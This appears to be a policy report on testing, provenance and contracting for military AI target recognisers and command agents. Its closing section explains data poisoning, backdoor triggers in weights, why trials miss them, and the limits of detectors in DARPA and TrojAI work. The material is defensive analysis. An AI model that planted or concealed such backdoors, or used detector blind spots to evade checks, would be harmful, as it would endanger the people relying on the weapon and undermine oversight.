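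To estimate error rates for combinations of conditions they have not tested, analysts usually assume that the effects of those conditions combine in a regular way. Suppose the munition errs 1% of the time in good conditions, snow triples the odds of an error and dusk doubles them. The analysts would predict that snow at dusk multiplies the odds by six, for an error rate of about 5.7%. But a neural network may not follow this pattern. If its training images included snow by day and bare ground at dusk, but never snow at dusk, the true rate could be far higher, and the analysts would have no warning without the training records.

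The methods in the manual differ a good deal in what they require from the upstream supplier.

| Method | What testers do | What they need from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the complete weapon | Count mistakes in realistic conditions | A model that stays the same during the trials |
| Tests of the model by itself | Run it on thousands of stored images | A copy that works outside the weapon |
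| Independent test set | Measure performance on images the developers have never had | The training images, or fingerprints of them |
| Measures of test adequacy | Calculate how far the test data differ from the training data | The training data, or detailed statistics about them |
| Designed experiments | Vary several conditions at once according to a plan | Nothing essential, but a count of training images for each condition helps |
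| Simulation | Fly a virtual munition over a virtual battlefield | A software version of the model and a description of its inputs and outputs |

The manual has an even longer list of things for testers to seek through the contract, including the trained weights, the methods and settings used to produce them, and access to the developer's computing environment, in enough detail to check the developer's results. A firm that sells a sealed recogniser to many customers would probably refuse most of this or charge a lot for it.

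The munition's recogniser learned from labelled pictures, so the manual covers it. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The Department plans to extend it to both when test procedures for them mature. Language models are generative, and companies have used reinforcement learning to train software for air combat, so the manual leaves out some of the most ambitious military uses of AI.

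It is also unclear how closely programmes follow the rules. Officials admitted to congressional auditors that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those guidelines cover much more than test data, so this is only weak evidence about testing.

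When testers get involved matters as much as the rules. GAO found that the Department's test policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely fail to involve testers when a programme is choosing its acquisition strategy. Testers who join after the integrator has signed its licence with the supplier are too late to ask for training records. The Department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. In November 2025, while GAO was finishing its work, Hegseth ordered the Department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

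### What simulation can add

Testers can supplement scarce real-world trials with simulation. A computer can fly the munition over a virtual battlefield a million times, in any weather, without endangering anyone. Those runs give a very precise estimate of how the recogniser performs in the simulator, but if the virtual snow is too clean or too evenly lit, that estimate can be wrong for real snow. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of the simulated flights in the real world. If the results agree well across a range of conditions, they have reason to trust the simulator for other conditions within that range, but much less reason to trust it beyond that range.

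Simulation can also cause its own form of leakage. Suppliers often train recognisers partly on computer-generated images, and the manual allows these in both training and test sets. If the supplier and the testers used the same software to generate images of tanks, the recogniser may have learned quirks of those images, and would then do better in the simulator than in the field. Testers can rule this out only if the supplier tells them which software it used.

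The Department's simulators still need improvement. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2025, calls for investment in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems, where testers could run a weapon's real hardware and software in realistic virtual conditions. DOT&E warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Department can produce validated models of them. In recent tests of electronic-warfare equipment for ships, testers had only two threat models approved by the intelligence agencies. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that few weapons programmes were testing a complete digital prototype in a digital version of its operating environment.

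### What went wrong in recent trials

In July 2025, one boat stalled during a US Navy test of autonomous drone boats off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported that August. The two boats came from rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and others rescued him.

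A person with direct knowledge of both incidents blamed them on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. L3Harris, a third company, supplied some of the control software. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The companies and the Navy did not publicly explain the accidents, so this account of the causes comes from one anonymous source.

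If that account is right, the accidents are a strong argument for testing finished systems. Each boat and each piece of software might have passed every test its maker ran on it alone, and the fault would still have appeared when they had to exchange messages at sea. Training data records would not have revealed the fault either.

The accidents provide almost no evidence about learned components, because nobody has publicly blamed one. The video shows one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). A learned recogniser might have missed the drifting boat, but the moving boat might equally have received a wrong command, or a person might have switched off its collision avoidance.

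The General Atomics crash of April 2026, which the company blamed on an autopilot miscalculation, is no better as evidence about learned components.

Learned components may fail more often than these cases suggest. Reporters hear about accidents, such as one boat leaping over another, more readily than about error rates. When a recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank during a trial, the only record is a line in a log file, which is probably classified.

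Successful demonstrations are equally hard to interpret. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft's formation flights and missile shots in 2026 show that aircraft and software from different firms can work together. But ten flights without an error would rule out only an error rate above about 26%, at 95% confidence, and only in similar conditions.

### AI agents in command systems

Trial results predict performance in real use least well for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps using tools and memory, usually with a language model at their core. In June 2026 the Department launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. If such software proposed the munition's targets, its mistakes could send even a carefully tested munition to the wrong target.

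Richard and colleagues examined how well existing tests would work for agents of this kind. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

One assumption is that testers can sort situations into classes and try an example from each. The researchers imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other takes away the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester might put both in the class "unit reassignments" and examine only the harmless one.

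Testers also assume that they control the system's inputs. They can show the recogniser the same picture twice, but an agent chooses its own sources as it works. If an agent does worse in a bad-weather scenario, the reason may be the weather or that it consulted different databases.

The sample-size formula is also hard to apply to an agent with a memory, because it requires independent trials of a system that stays the same, and the agent carries information from each trial to the next. Testers can wipe the memory before each trial, which makes the trials more nearly independent, but then they are testing a blank agent that no headquarters will use. If they keep the memory, the agent they test in March will differ from the one in use in June, even if nobody has updated the software and version control records no change.

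Long chains of steps make testing harder. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only about 61% of the time. Real steps depend on the ones before them, so testers cannot calculate the chain's reliability from tests of single steps. Combining two models can also produce behaviour that neither shows alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although attacks on either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

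The argument is persuasive, but it rests mostly on reasoning about methods, not measurement. The researchers ran no tests of agents and relied on public documents and a dozen interviews. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems. The researchers also excluded conventional machine learning, so their conclusions do not apply to an image recogniser with frozen weights.

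They believe testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature, for example that an agent is fit for one defined role, or that its results vary by no more than a stated amount from run to run. They also propose that test results should expire after a set time or when defined conditions change. Knowledge of the agent's training would help less than it does for the recogniser, because even with complete training records a tester cannot predict what the agent's memory will contain after three months in a headquarters.

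### An experiment that could settle the question for recognisers

A fairly simple experiment could test the dispute about recognisers. The Department could take 20 recognisers from different suppliers and give two teams the same trial results, with one team also getting the training records. Both teams would predict each recogniser's error rate in ten conditions that neither had tried, such as snow, smoke or a new type of netting. A third group would then measure the real rates.

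If the team without records predicted the rates about as well, the Department could stop pressing suppliers for their data and spend the money on trials. A much better result from the team with records would show how much the records improve prediction. The result might also depend on the kind of record. A one-page count of images by season might be nearly as useful as the full data set, and suppliers would share it far more willingly.

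The experiment would not have to be enormous, because the errors that matter most are the large ones. If a recogniser fails 20% of the time in some condition, 30 trials have a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one mistake. Testing 20 recognisers in ten conditions would take 6,000 trials, and most of these could use new footage from the munition's own camera, shown to all 20 recognisers. The main difficulty would be getting suppliers to take part. Those with careless records would be the least likely to volunteer, so the Department might have to make participation a condition of sale.

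For agents, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the same tests over time. Testers could give an agent a set of tasks before a headquarters starts using it, then give the same tasks to a copy with its accumulated memory three and six months later. If the results stayed close, the worry that test results go out of date would look exaggerated for that kind of agent. If they changed, the rate of change would suggest how soon a test result should expire.

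## What an integrator can find out about a model it did not train

What the integrator can learn depends mostly on what people recorded during training and what its contracts entitle it to see. It can also work out a little by examining the model, but nobody can recover a list of training images from the weights. If the supplier kept poor records, even a willing supplier may be unable to answer questions about the notional munition's recogniser.

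### What a full record would contain

Provenance is the documented history of a model, from its data and labels to its latest changes. A full record would identify each file by its hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the record | Example for the munition's recogniser | What the integrator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Image sources | 400,000 aerial photographs from two data firms, with the date, place, camera and flight for each | Whether they include snow, and whether any are also in the test set |
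| Labelling rules | "Label a vehicle as a tank only if the turret is visible"; two labellers per image; how often they disagreed | How labellers treated half-hidden trucks |
| Base model | Maker, version and hash of the pre-trained weights | Whether the law bars the maker |
| Training runs | Code version, settings, excluded images and discarded versions | Whether developers chose the version with the best test score |
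| Adaptation | The government images used for fine-tuning, with error rates before and after | Whether fine-tuning made any condition worse |
| Compression | The program that shrank the network for the onboard computer, with hashes before and after | Whether the munition carries the model that testers flew |
| Deployed settings | Score threshold, list of permitted targets and camera settings | Whether the trials used the same settings |

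The record also has to link these entries to each other, because even excellent notes on one version of a model are of little use if the munition carried another. If a munition hits a bus, investigators need to trace the munition's serial number to the model file it carried, then to the training run that produced the file, and then to the images of buses in that run.

### Closed, downloadable and custom models

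With a closed commercial model, the integrator usually gets sealed software, instructions for connecting it, a licence and the supplier's own test scores. It may also get a model card, which summarises intended uses and known weaknesses. The integrator can hash the sealed file and test it on its own images, but may not learn whose base model the supplier started from. Some buyers never hold the model. GAO reviewed 13 federal AI acquisitions and found that most of the licences were for software the vendor provided as a service.

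An openly downloadable model comes with its weights, so the integrator can examine and fine-tune them. Developers often publish a technical paper, but much less often the training images. If they publish a list of web links to the images instead, it becomes incomplete as pages disappear. The integrator also has to make sure that it downloaded the developer's file and not an altered copy that somebody else uploaded.

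An integrator can get the best training records for a custom model it commissions from a subcontractor, because it can specify what to record before work begins. It can write the labelling rules and ask for a record of every training run. But most subcontractors fine-tune a model that another supplier has already trained, so even complete records of the fine-tuning would leave out the original training, which may have shaped most of the model's behaviour.

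### AI bills of materials

Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components in their products. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, companies can search their lists to see whether they use it. Lugo and Davis want a version that also covers data and models, because a buyer inherits any fault in the pre-trained weights, including the effects of poisoned data.

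Two formats are in wide use. The Linux Foundation's SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 (2024). It gives each dataset and model its own entry and links them with labelled relationships such as "trained on" and "tested on". CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 (2023). It can attach a model card to each model and list the earlier models it was derived from.

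Either format would help if, for example, a data firm discovered that its staff had labelled hundreds of buses as tanks. Within minutes, a programme office with complete lists could find every weapon whose model used those images. Without the lists, it would have to call each integrator, which would then call its subcontractors.

But most of the AI-specific fields in the bill-of-materials format are optional. A supplier could describe its data as "aerial images, various sources" and the file would still be valid. The format also does not test whether an entry is true. The Army therefore gave up less than it might seem when it decided in 2024 to accept a summary card instead of a full bill of materials, unless it would have required suppliers to fill in specific fields and checked some of the answers.

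### What hashes and signatures prove

A common hashing method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) attempts. The integrator can therefore confirm that the model on a munition is identical to the one in the trials by comparing their hashes.

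A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that it has not changed since, but it does not show that the file is any good.

Neither tool can show that the weights came from the data on the list. Let D be the training data, s the settings and w the weights. The supplier can provide correct hashes of all three, but the integrator needs to know whether

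w = Train(D, s)

and comparing hashes cannot establish this. A supplier could hash and sign a folder of snow scenes that it never used. It could also honestly sign a folder full of wrong labels.

An auditor could check the claim by training the model again, but this may be expensive, and rounding differences between computers mean that the second set of weights will rarely match exactly. A cheaper method is to have the supplier save the weights at regular intervals. The auditor then repeats a random selection of the intervals and checks that the results are close. If the supplier falsified 5 of 100 intervals and the auditor repeats 20, the chance of catching at least one is

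1 − (80 · 79 · 78 · 77 · 76) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) ≈ 68%

The auditor needs the training data for this method, but the integrator does not. The method also works only if the supplier saved the intermediate weights, so the requirement to save them has to be in the contract before training starts.

### The Purdue study of a targeting programme and a flight planner

The Department could solve part of this problem by telling programme offices to ask for a linked record. Lugo and Davis of Purdue University looked for such an instruction in their study of the software pathway. Their AI example was a targeting programme that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. It has to run close to the fighting, where communications are poor. Their conventional example calculates fuel-efficient flight plans from aircraft data, weather and airspace restrictions.

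The guidance received one of three ratings on each of five concerns. It was rated "explicit" if it contained a direct instruction, such as a required document or a named responsibility, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to follow consistently, and "absent" if it offered no meaningful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting programme | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
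| Data governance and data rights | Partial | What to record about data origins, label quality and dataset versions |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Little, if the office also finds and uses the CDAO's separate AI guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link data, weights, software and deployed settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | When declining performance should lead to retraining and a new approval |
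| Human oversight | Partial | Which document or review should confirm that people can override the system |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. Its weather and airspace data already have official owners and regular updates, and ordinary version control can trace each release. Lugo and Davis found that vague guidance mainly caused trouble for the programme with a trained model, rather than across the pathway.

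Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement for a traceability record linking each release to its dataset versions, training settings, weights, other software and deployed configuration. After a bad targeting recommendation, an office without such a record might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, corrupted training data or a faulty model from another company. It might also struggle to return to an earlier version it knew was sound. Lugo and Davis propose making the record compulsory and adding an annex on training and test data to each programme's data strategy.

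One of the two researchers assigned all the ratings because the other had no direct experience of defense acquisition, so nobody measured whether a second expert would agree. The programmes were imaginary, and the five situations came from a list of ten. The study covers only planning, and a careless office may ignore even explicit guidance.

The finding about the missing record is more reliable than the ratings. Another reader might rate the traceability guidance "absent" or "explicit", but anyone can check the same documents for a mandatory record of this kind. A useful next step would be to check 20 real contracts for such a record.

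### Why contracts fail to secure the record

The government's rights to a company's data generally depend on who paid to develop it, as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains. The Department's standard contract rules apply the principle roughly as follows.

| Who paid | What the government may normally do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use, change and share the material without restriction |
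| The government and the company | Use it and share it for government purposes, usually for five years, and then without restriction |
| The company alone | Use it mainly inside the government, with tight limits on sharing |
| The company, for software it sells commercially | Whatever the company's ordinary licence allows |

The munition's supplier trained its recogniser at its own expense and sells it commercially, so the supplier's ordinary licence applies. The subcontractor then fine-tuned the recogniser with government money. If the fine-tuning adjusted every weight, private and government money both paid for each weight's final value, and nobody can separate the two contributions as they could separate two pieces of code. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by keeping their changes in a separate file, called an adapter, which the computer combines with the original weights when the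 model runs.

A right to use data is also worthless if the company never delivers it. The Department lists the data it wants in each contract, so the supplier has to deliver training images or labelling instructions only if they are on the list. By law, the Department has unlimited rights to most data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training of personnel, but not to detailed manufacturing or process data. A programme office could argue that retraining a recogniser is maintenance, and the supplier could reply that its dataset is part of its manufacturing process. Both arguments are plausible because the rule suits hardware much better than models.

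Even for ordinary weapons, the Department often manages intellectual property and technical data badly. GAO examined five weapons programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine. None of the completed intellectual property strategies included everything the Department requires. Staff received thousands of data deliverables and struggled to check whether they were complete. GAO recommended an intellectual property strategy for the F-35 in 2014, and the programme released one in July 2025. An office that cannot tell whether it has all the drawings for an aircraft part will probably find it even harder to check whether a dataset of 400,000 images is complete.

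The problem multiplies further down the supply chain. The Department's usual clause on technical data requires a contractor to pass the clause on when a subcontractor's data is due for delivery to the government. Like NATO's AQAP-2110, it does not help if the main contract never asked for training records. Suppose four agreements connect the Army to the data firm, and each independently has an 80% chance of requiring the records. The chance that all four do is

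0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The same clause forbids prime contractors to use their power over subcontracts as leverage to obtain rights in a subcontractor's data. This protects small companies from large ones, but it also means the integrator cannot simply demand rights in the supplier's data as a condition of a contract.

### What Maven and the XM-30 show about bargaining

After problems with Maven's first contracts, which had no enforceable AI requirements, officials met for two days with lawyers, contracting staff and the programme team to decide what intellectual property and data rights they needed. They wrote more specific terms into later contracts but told GAO that they still needed training on the clauses. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. While an office still has several acceptable vendors, it can demand records from all of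 them and drop any that refuse, but it has much less leverage once it has built its system around one.

The Army licenses the Maven Smart System from Palantir, which owns it. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* warns that such outsourcing may be convenient and cheap at first, but gives the military less reason to build the expertise to understand the system's risks.

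The Army had leverage over the XM-30 combat vehicle and used it to reject a model licence priced at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. GAO does not report whether the offer included any training records. A supplier that can ask this much for a licence has a strong incentive to charge separately for those records, and a buyer already arguing about price may drop its request for them first.

Some officials on more established AI programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. For the munition, this would mean paying for a large, well-documented set of labelled images and letting suppliers compete to train recognisers on it. The Army could then replace a recogniser without starting again, and it would know what the images contained, though it would still know little about the base model.

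GAO found that the Defense Department had no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, so each office has been learning largely on its own. The Department agreed to GAO's recommendation to collect these lessons, including good contract clauses.

### Why suppliers withhold their records

A supplier's choice of training data can be its most valuable secret. Competitors can buy similar computers and read the same research papers, but they may not know which images made the recogniser work in fog. Trade-secret law protects this knowledge only while the supplier takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The integrator may also be a competitor. In the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, both aircraft makers are in the pool of software vendors, so a smaller software firm could reasonably fear giving either of them its training records.

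Some suppliers cannot legally share everything. A data firm may have sold a supplier images on the condition that it not pass them on. Sharing a list of images taken from the web could also help copyright owners sue. And if a record revealed a shortage of snow scenes, an enemy who obtained it would know when to attack.

A supplier with thousands of commercial customers may also have little financial reason to prepare special documents for one munition. GAO reports that demanding more data than necessary can raise costs or lead contractors to refuse to bid.

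These reasons justify limiting who sees the records, but not failing to keep them. A government tester or an independent auditor could inspect the images without giving the integrator a copy. The Department's usual technical-data clause already lets a subcontractor send restricted data directly to the government, which would avoid the problem of rival integrators.

### Rules on foreign models and supply-chain security

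Congress has focused on security and national origin. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up adoption.

The act bars contractors from using AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or certain related entities in their work for the Department. The text of the ban, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, gave them 30 days to comply. For AI from other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the Secretary of Defense only had to consider issuing guidance against models he found to be a risk, and contractors must avoid those models only if he issues it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises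 the ban as if it covered all systems from these countries, which is broader than the act's wording.

The Secretary can also waive the ban case by case for purposes such as testing, operational military activities or "mission critical functions". A weapon could easily fall under the last two.

*AI supply chain and security*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, compares the ban with the 2019 restrictions on Huawei's telecommunications equipment. An inspector can read the maker's name on a router, but the integrator of the munition would have to know whose weights its supplier started from, and the act does not require the supplier to disclose this.

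The ban is also unclear about models derived from banned ones. It applies to any AI "or successor artificial intelligence" developed by the named companies, which plainly covers a new version from DeepSeek. If an American firm fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights, the result still contains DeepSeek's work, and a cautious integrator should treat it as barred. But the firm could argue that it developed the successor itself. That argument is stronger if the firm trained new weights to imitate DeepSeek's answers, a method called distillation.

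Another part of the act requires the Department to develop a broader security framework, covering risks such as tampering and data poisoning, and to make it binding on contractors. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the protected technology includes a system's weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software. But the requirements concern keeping these things secure, not handing them over. They also apply only to firms that have a contract or other agreement with the Department. The munition's upstream supplier deals only with the subcontractor, so the requirements would reach it only through the firms in between.

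Congress set no deadline for the framework but required the Department to report its progress by 16 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. The article notes that the Department's earlier cybersecurity certification for contractors began with a 2019 law and took years to take effect. The Department must also weigh the framework's benefits against the harm of slowing AI development.

A separate department-wide security policy was due in June 2026. It must address threats including supply-chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which a file of weights contains a malicious program that runs when a computer loads it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) also required a report by 31 August on the Department's AI security, including the risks of models from foreign countries of concern. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cybersecurity is one area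 of AI safety where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. These rules may therefore fare better than others.

The 2027 act could go further. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A House subcommittee's draft from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set up a system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and would require updated policies on autonomous weapons to cover auditability. Incident investigators would soon notice if nobody could trace a model's history, which might encourage offices to ask for records earlier.

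The House committee also adopted an amendment giving the Department access to technical data for maintaining and repairing its equipment, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The amendment would help with the munition only if "repair" included retraining a model. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a separate bipartisan Senate bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

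### How far an integrator can detect a model's descent

If the integrator has the weights, it can compare them with those of a suspected ancestor. Write the weights of the two models' main layers as long lists of numbers, a and b. Their cosine similarity is

a · b / (|a| |b|)

Two identical lists score 1. Two unrelated random lists of d numbers typically score within a few multiples of 1/√d of zero, and for 25 million weights, 1/√d is 0.0002. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy usually scores close to 1. A score like 0.95 would be very hard to explain by chance.

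A supplier could disguise the copy by reordering the units inside the network, along with their connections, without changing any of the outputs. This would make the simple comparison fail, although more careful tests try to match up the units first. Heavy retraining or removing large parts of the network makes detection harder.

These comparisons also require the ancestor's weights, so they can work for a foreign model that anyone can download, but not for one whose developer keeps them secret. If the supplier delivers the recogniser as sealed software, the integrator can't make the comparison because it can't read the recogniser's weights.

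A model distilled from another contains no copied weights for an integrator to find. It may share some of the original model's unusual mistakes, such as calling the same odd-looking tractor a tank, but unrelated models trained on the same photographs may also make that mistake. Similar errors are therefore a reason to ask questions, but they rarely prove that one model was derived from the other. A labelling firm might even have used a foreign model to draw the boxes around vehicles without telling the supplier. Only accurate records or testimony from the people involved would reliably reveal that.

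### How much disclosure would be enough

The integrator does not need every training image to make good decisions about the munition. For the mode in which an operator picks each target, a short package could answer most of its questions:

- the hash of the delivered model and the name of its base model;
- the number of training images by terrain, season, light and vehicle type;
- the labelling rules and how often labellers disagreed;
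- fingerprints that let testers look for overlap with their own images;
- a list of the conditions in which the supplier measured performance, with the results.

A supplier with decent records could probably prepare this in days, and it would reveal much less than the full dataset.

For the mode in which the munition selects its own targets, someone outside the supplier should check the supplier's answers. A government tester could visit the supplier and examine 1,000 randomly chosen training images there, so the images would not have to leave the building. If none showed snow, the tester could say with 95% confidence that snow scenes made up less than about 0.3% of the data. During the same visit, the tester could also measure how often the labels were wrong.

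The tester would also need evidence that these were the images the supplier used. The supplier could give the government a hash of the dataset before training and save intermediate weights for the auditor to check afterwards. This is practical for a new recogniser but too late for one the supplier has already trained.

An older model might still be acceptable if the supplier could reconstruct most of its history and the munition performed well in varied trials. If the supplier refused to say anything about the training images, the integrator should treat every condition outside the trials as untested and ask the Army to restrict the munition accordingly. A competing supplier with a slightly worse test score but good records of how its model was trained might then be the better choice, because commanders could use its recogniser in more places.

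## Whether red-teaming finds hidden and hostile faults

Even a supplier with careful records may not know that somebody tampered with its data, and a dishonest one would keep the tampering out of the records. An integrator worried about this can use red-teaming, in which people or programs act as an adversary and try to make the system fail. Red teams can often find inputs that fool an image recogniser, but they are much less reliable at finding backdoors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect certain backdoors in a practical amount of time.

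### Three threats and the access needed to test for each

An enemy can alter what a weapon's sensors detect. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gives the civilian example of an altered stop sign that a person could still read easily but a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit. With the notional munition, the enemy might paint its tanks with a pattern that makes the recogniser label them as trucks. The enemy doesn't need to tamper with the model, because the weakness is a by-product of normal training.

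An enemy can also corrupt the training data before the supplier uses it, which engineers call data poisoning. An employee of the labelling firm could do it, or a stranger who posts pictures online hoping a data firm will collect them. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, but careful poisoning hardly affects its test scores while teaching it one extra rule, such as to ignore any tank with a certain mark on its roof.

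That extra rule is a backdoor. Someone with access to the finished model can also build a backdoor directly into the weights. Inspecting the training images would not reveal this kind, because it leaves no trace in them.

An integrator with a sealed recogniser can only query it, by feeding in images and reading the outputs. The table shows how much these queries can reveal.

| Threat | Testing with queries alone | What weights or data add |
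|---|---|---|
| Inputs altered in the field | Works fairly well | Weights make the search for weaknesses much faster |
| Corrupted training data | Can reveal general damage, such as many errors on one type of vehicle | The data let testers look for wrong labels and odd images |
| Backdoor in the weights | Works only if testers happen to use the trigger | Weights let testers look for statistical oddities or work backwards to a trigger |

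Querying a recogniser works better for finding altered inputs that fool it than for finding backdoors, because its scores can guide the search. If a painted pattern lowers the score for "tank" from 0.9 to 0.7, the red team knows it is making progress. The scores give no such guidance toward a well-made backdoor, because half of the trigger may have no effect.

### Why ordinary trials miss a backdoor

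Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one image out of every million. By the same formula that gives the number of error-free trials, testers who want a 95% chance of seeing it at least once need

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000

random images, or about three million. Nobody could fly the munition that often. A computer could get through three million stored images in about 17 hours at 50 images a second, but the testers would also have to recognise what they had found. If the recogniser mislabels 2 images in 100 anyway, they would see about 60,000 ordinary mistakes and about three that the trigger caused.

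One in a million is also an optimistic figure for the testers, because a sensible attacker would choose a mark that almost never appears by chance, so that nobody sets off the backdoor before the war. A red team can improve its odds by guessing which marks an attacker might choose, but it cannot try them all.

### GARD, SABER and the Department's own red teams

DARPA's first large programme on these attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. Most defences at the time protected a model against specific, known attacks, and DARPA wanted broader ones. The programme produced Armory, a testbed in which researchers run defences against known attacks and vary the scenario to check that the results repeat. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library for testing models against several kinds of attack, including altered inputs and poisoning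 (DARPA, 2021). DARPA later handed defensive tools from the programme to the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

Tools like these let an integrator run a standard set of attacks with little effort. But a recogniser that withstands every attack in a library may still fail against a new one, and DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that are getting better at beating defences and need less and less knowledge of the model.

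A newer DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests attacks on AI in the field. Researchers have usually tested them in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, so the risks to military systems in use "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said there is no well-developed way to check AI-enabled systems already on the battlefield for weaknesses to such attacks. SABER is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model for checking autonomous ground and air systems.

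DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes part of the red-teaming design. The red team combines several companies or research groups with different skills, such as hacking and making deceptive physical objects. It must consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA gives it varying amounts of information about the system to see how much access matters. If a team with the model's weights finds many more faults than one that can only send queries, the Department can estimate what it loses by accepting a sealed model. DARPA does not appear to have published results yet.

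The Department has also tried red-teaming by large groups. In a CDAO pilot that ended around the start of 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts probed three language models for use in military medicine and reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Faults in a medical chatbot are very weak evidence about a recogniser in a munition. Results from any similar work on targeting models are probably classified.

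### What TrojAI found about detecting backdoors

The best public evidence on backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests. The organisers trained many models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams wrote programs to detect which models had backdoors, and testers ran the programs on models that the teams had never seen. The contests began with image classification in 2020, moved on to object detection (the munition's task) in 2022, and had reached large language models by 2024.

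The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the testers have a reference set of similar models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input change that would set off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew. An integrator with a sealed recogniser generally can't use either method.

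The munition's recogniser is small by current standards, which helps. But several of the findings suggest that buying a detector and running it on every delivery may not be reliable. The detectors tended to overfit to the models in one contest, and their results could change greatly when the organisers trained the models differently. A detector tuned on one supplier's recognisers might therefore do badly on another's.

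Detectors can also miss weak backdoors, which work only some of the time. Such a backdoor would still help an enemy if, for example, it hid 40 of their 100 tanks. In the 2024 language-model contest, the four best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. When testers ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in an earlier contest on question answering, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones.

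False alarms were another persistent problem. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that behaves much like a backdoor. Finding one is useful because an enemy could exploit it, but it does not show that anybody tampered with the model.

False alarms matter more if sabotage is rare. Suppose that one supplied model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

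(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

A programme office could not reasonably accuse a supplier on that evidence, but it could cite the alarm when asking for the training images or a second test by a different method. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

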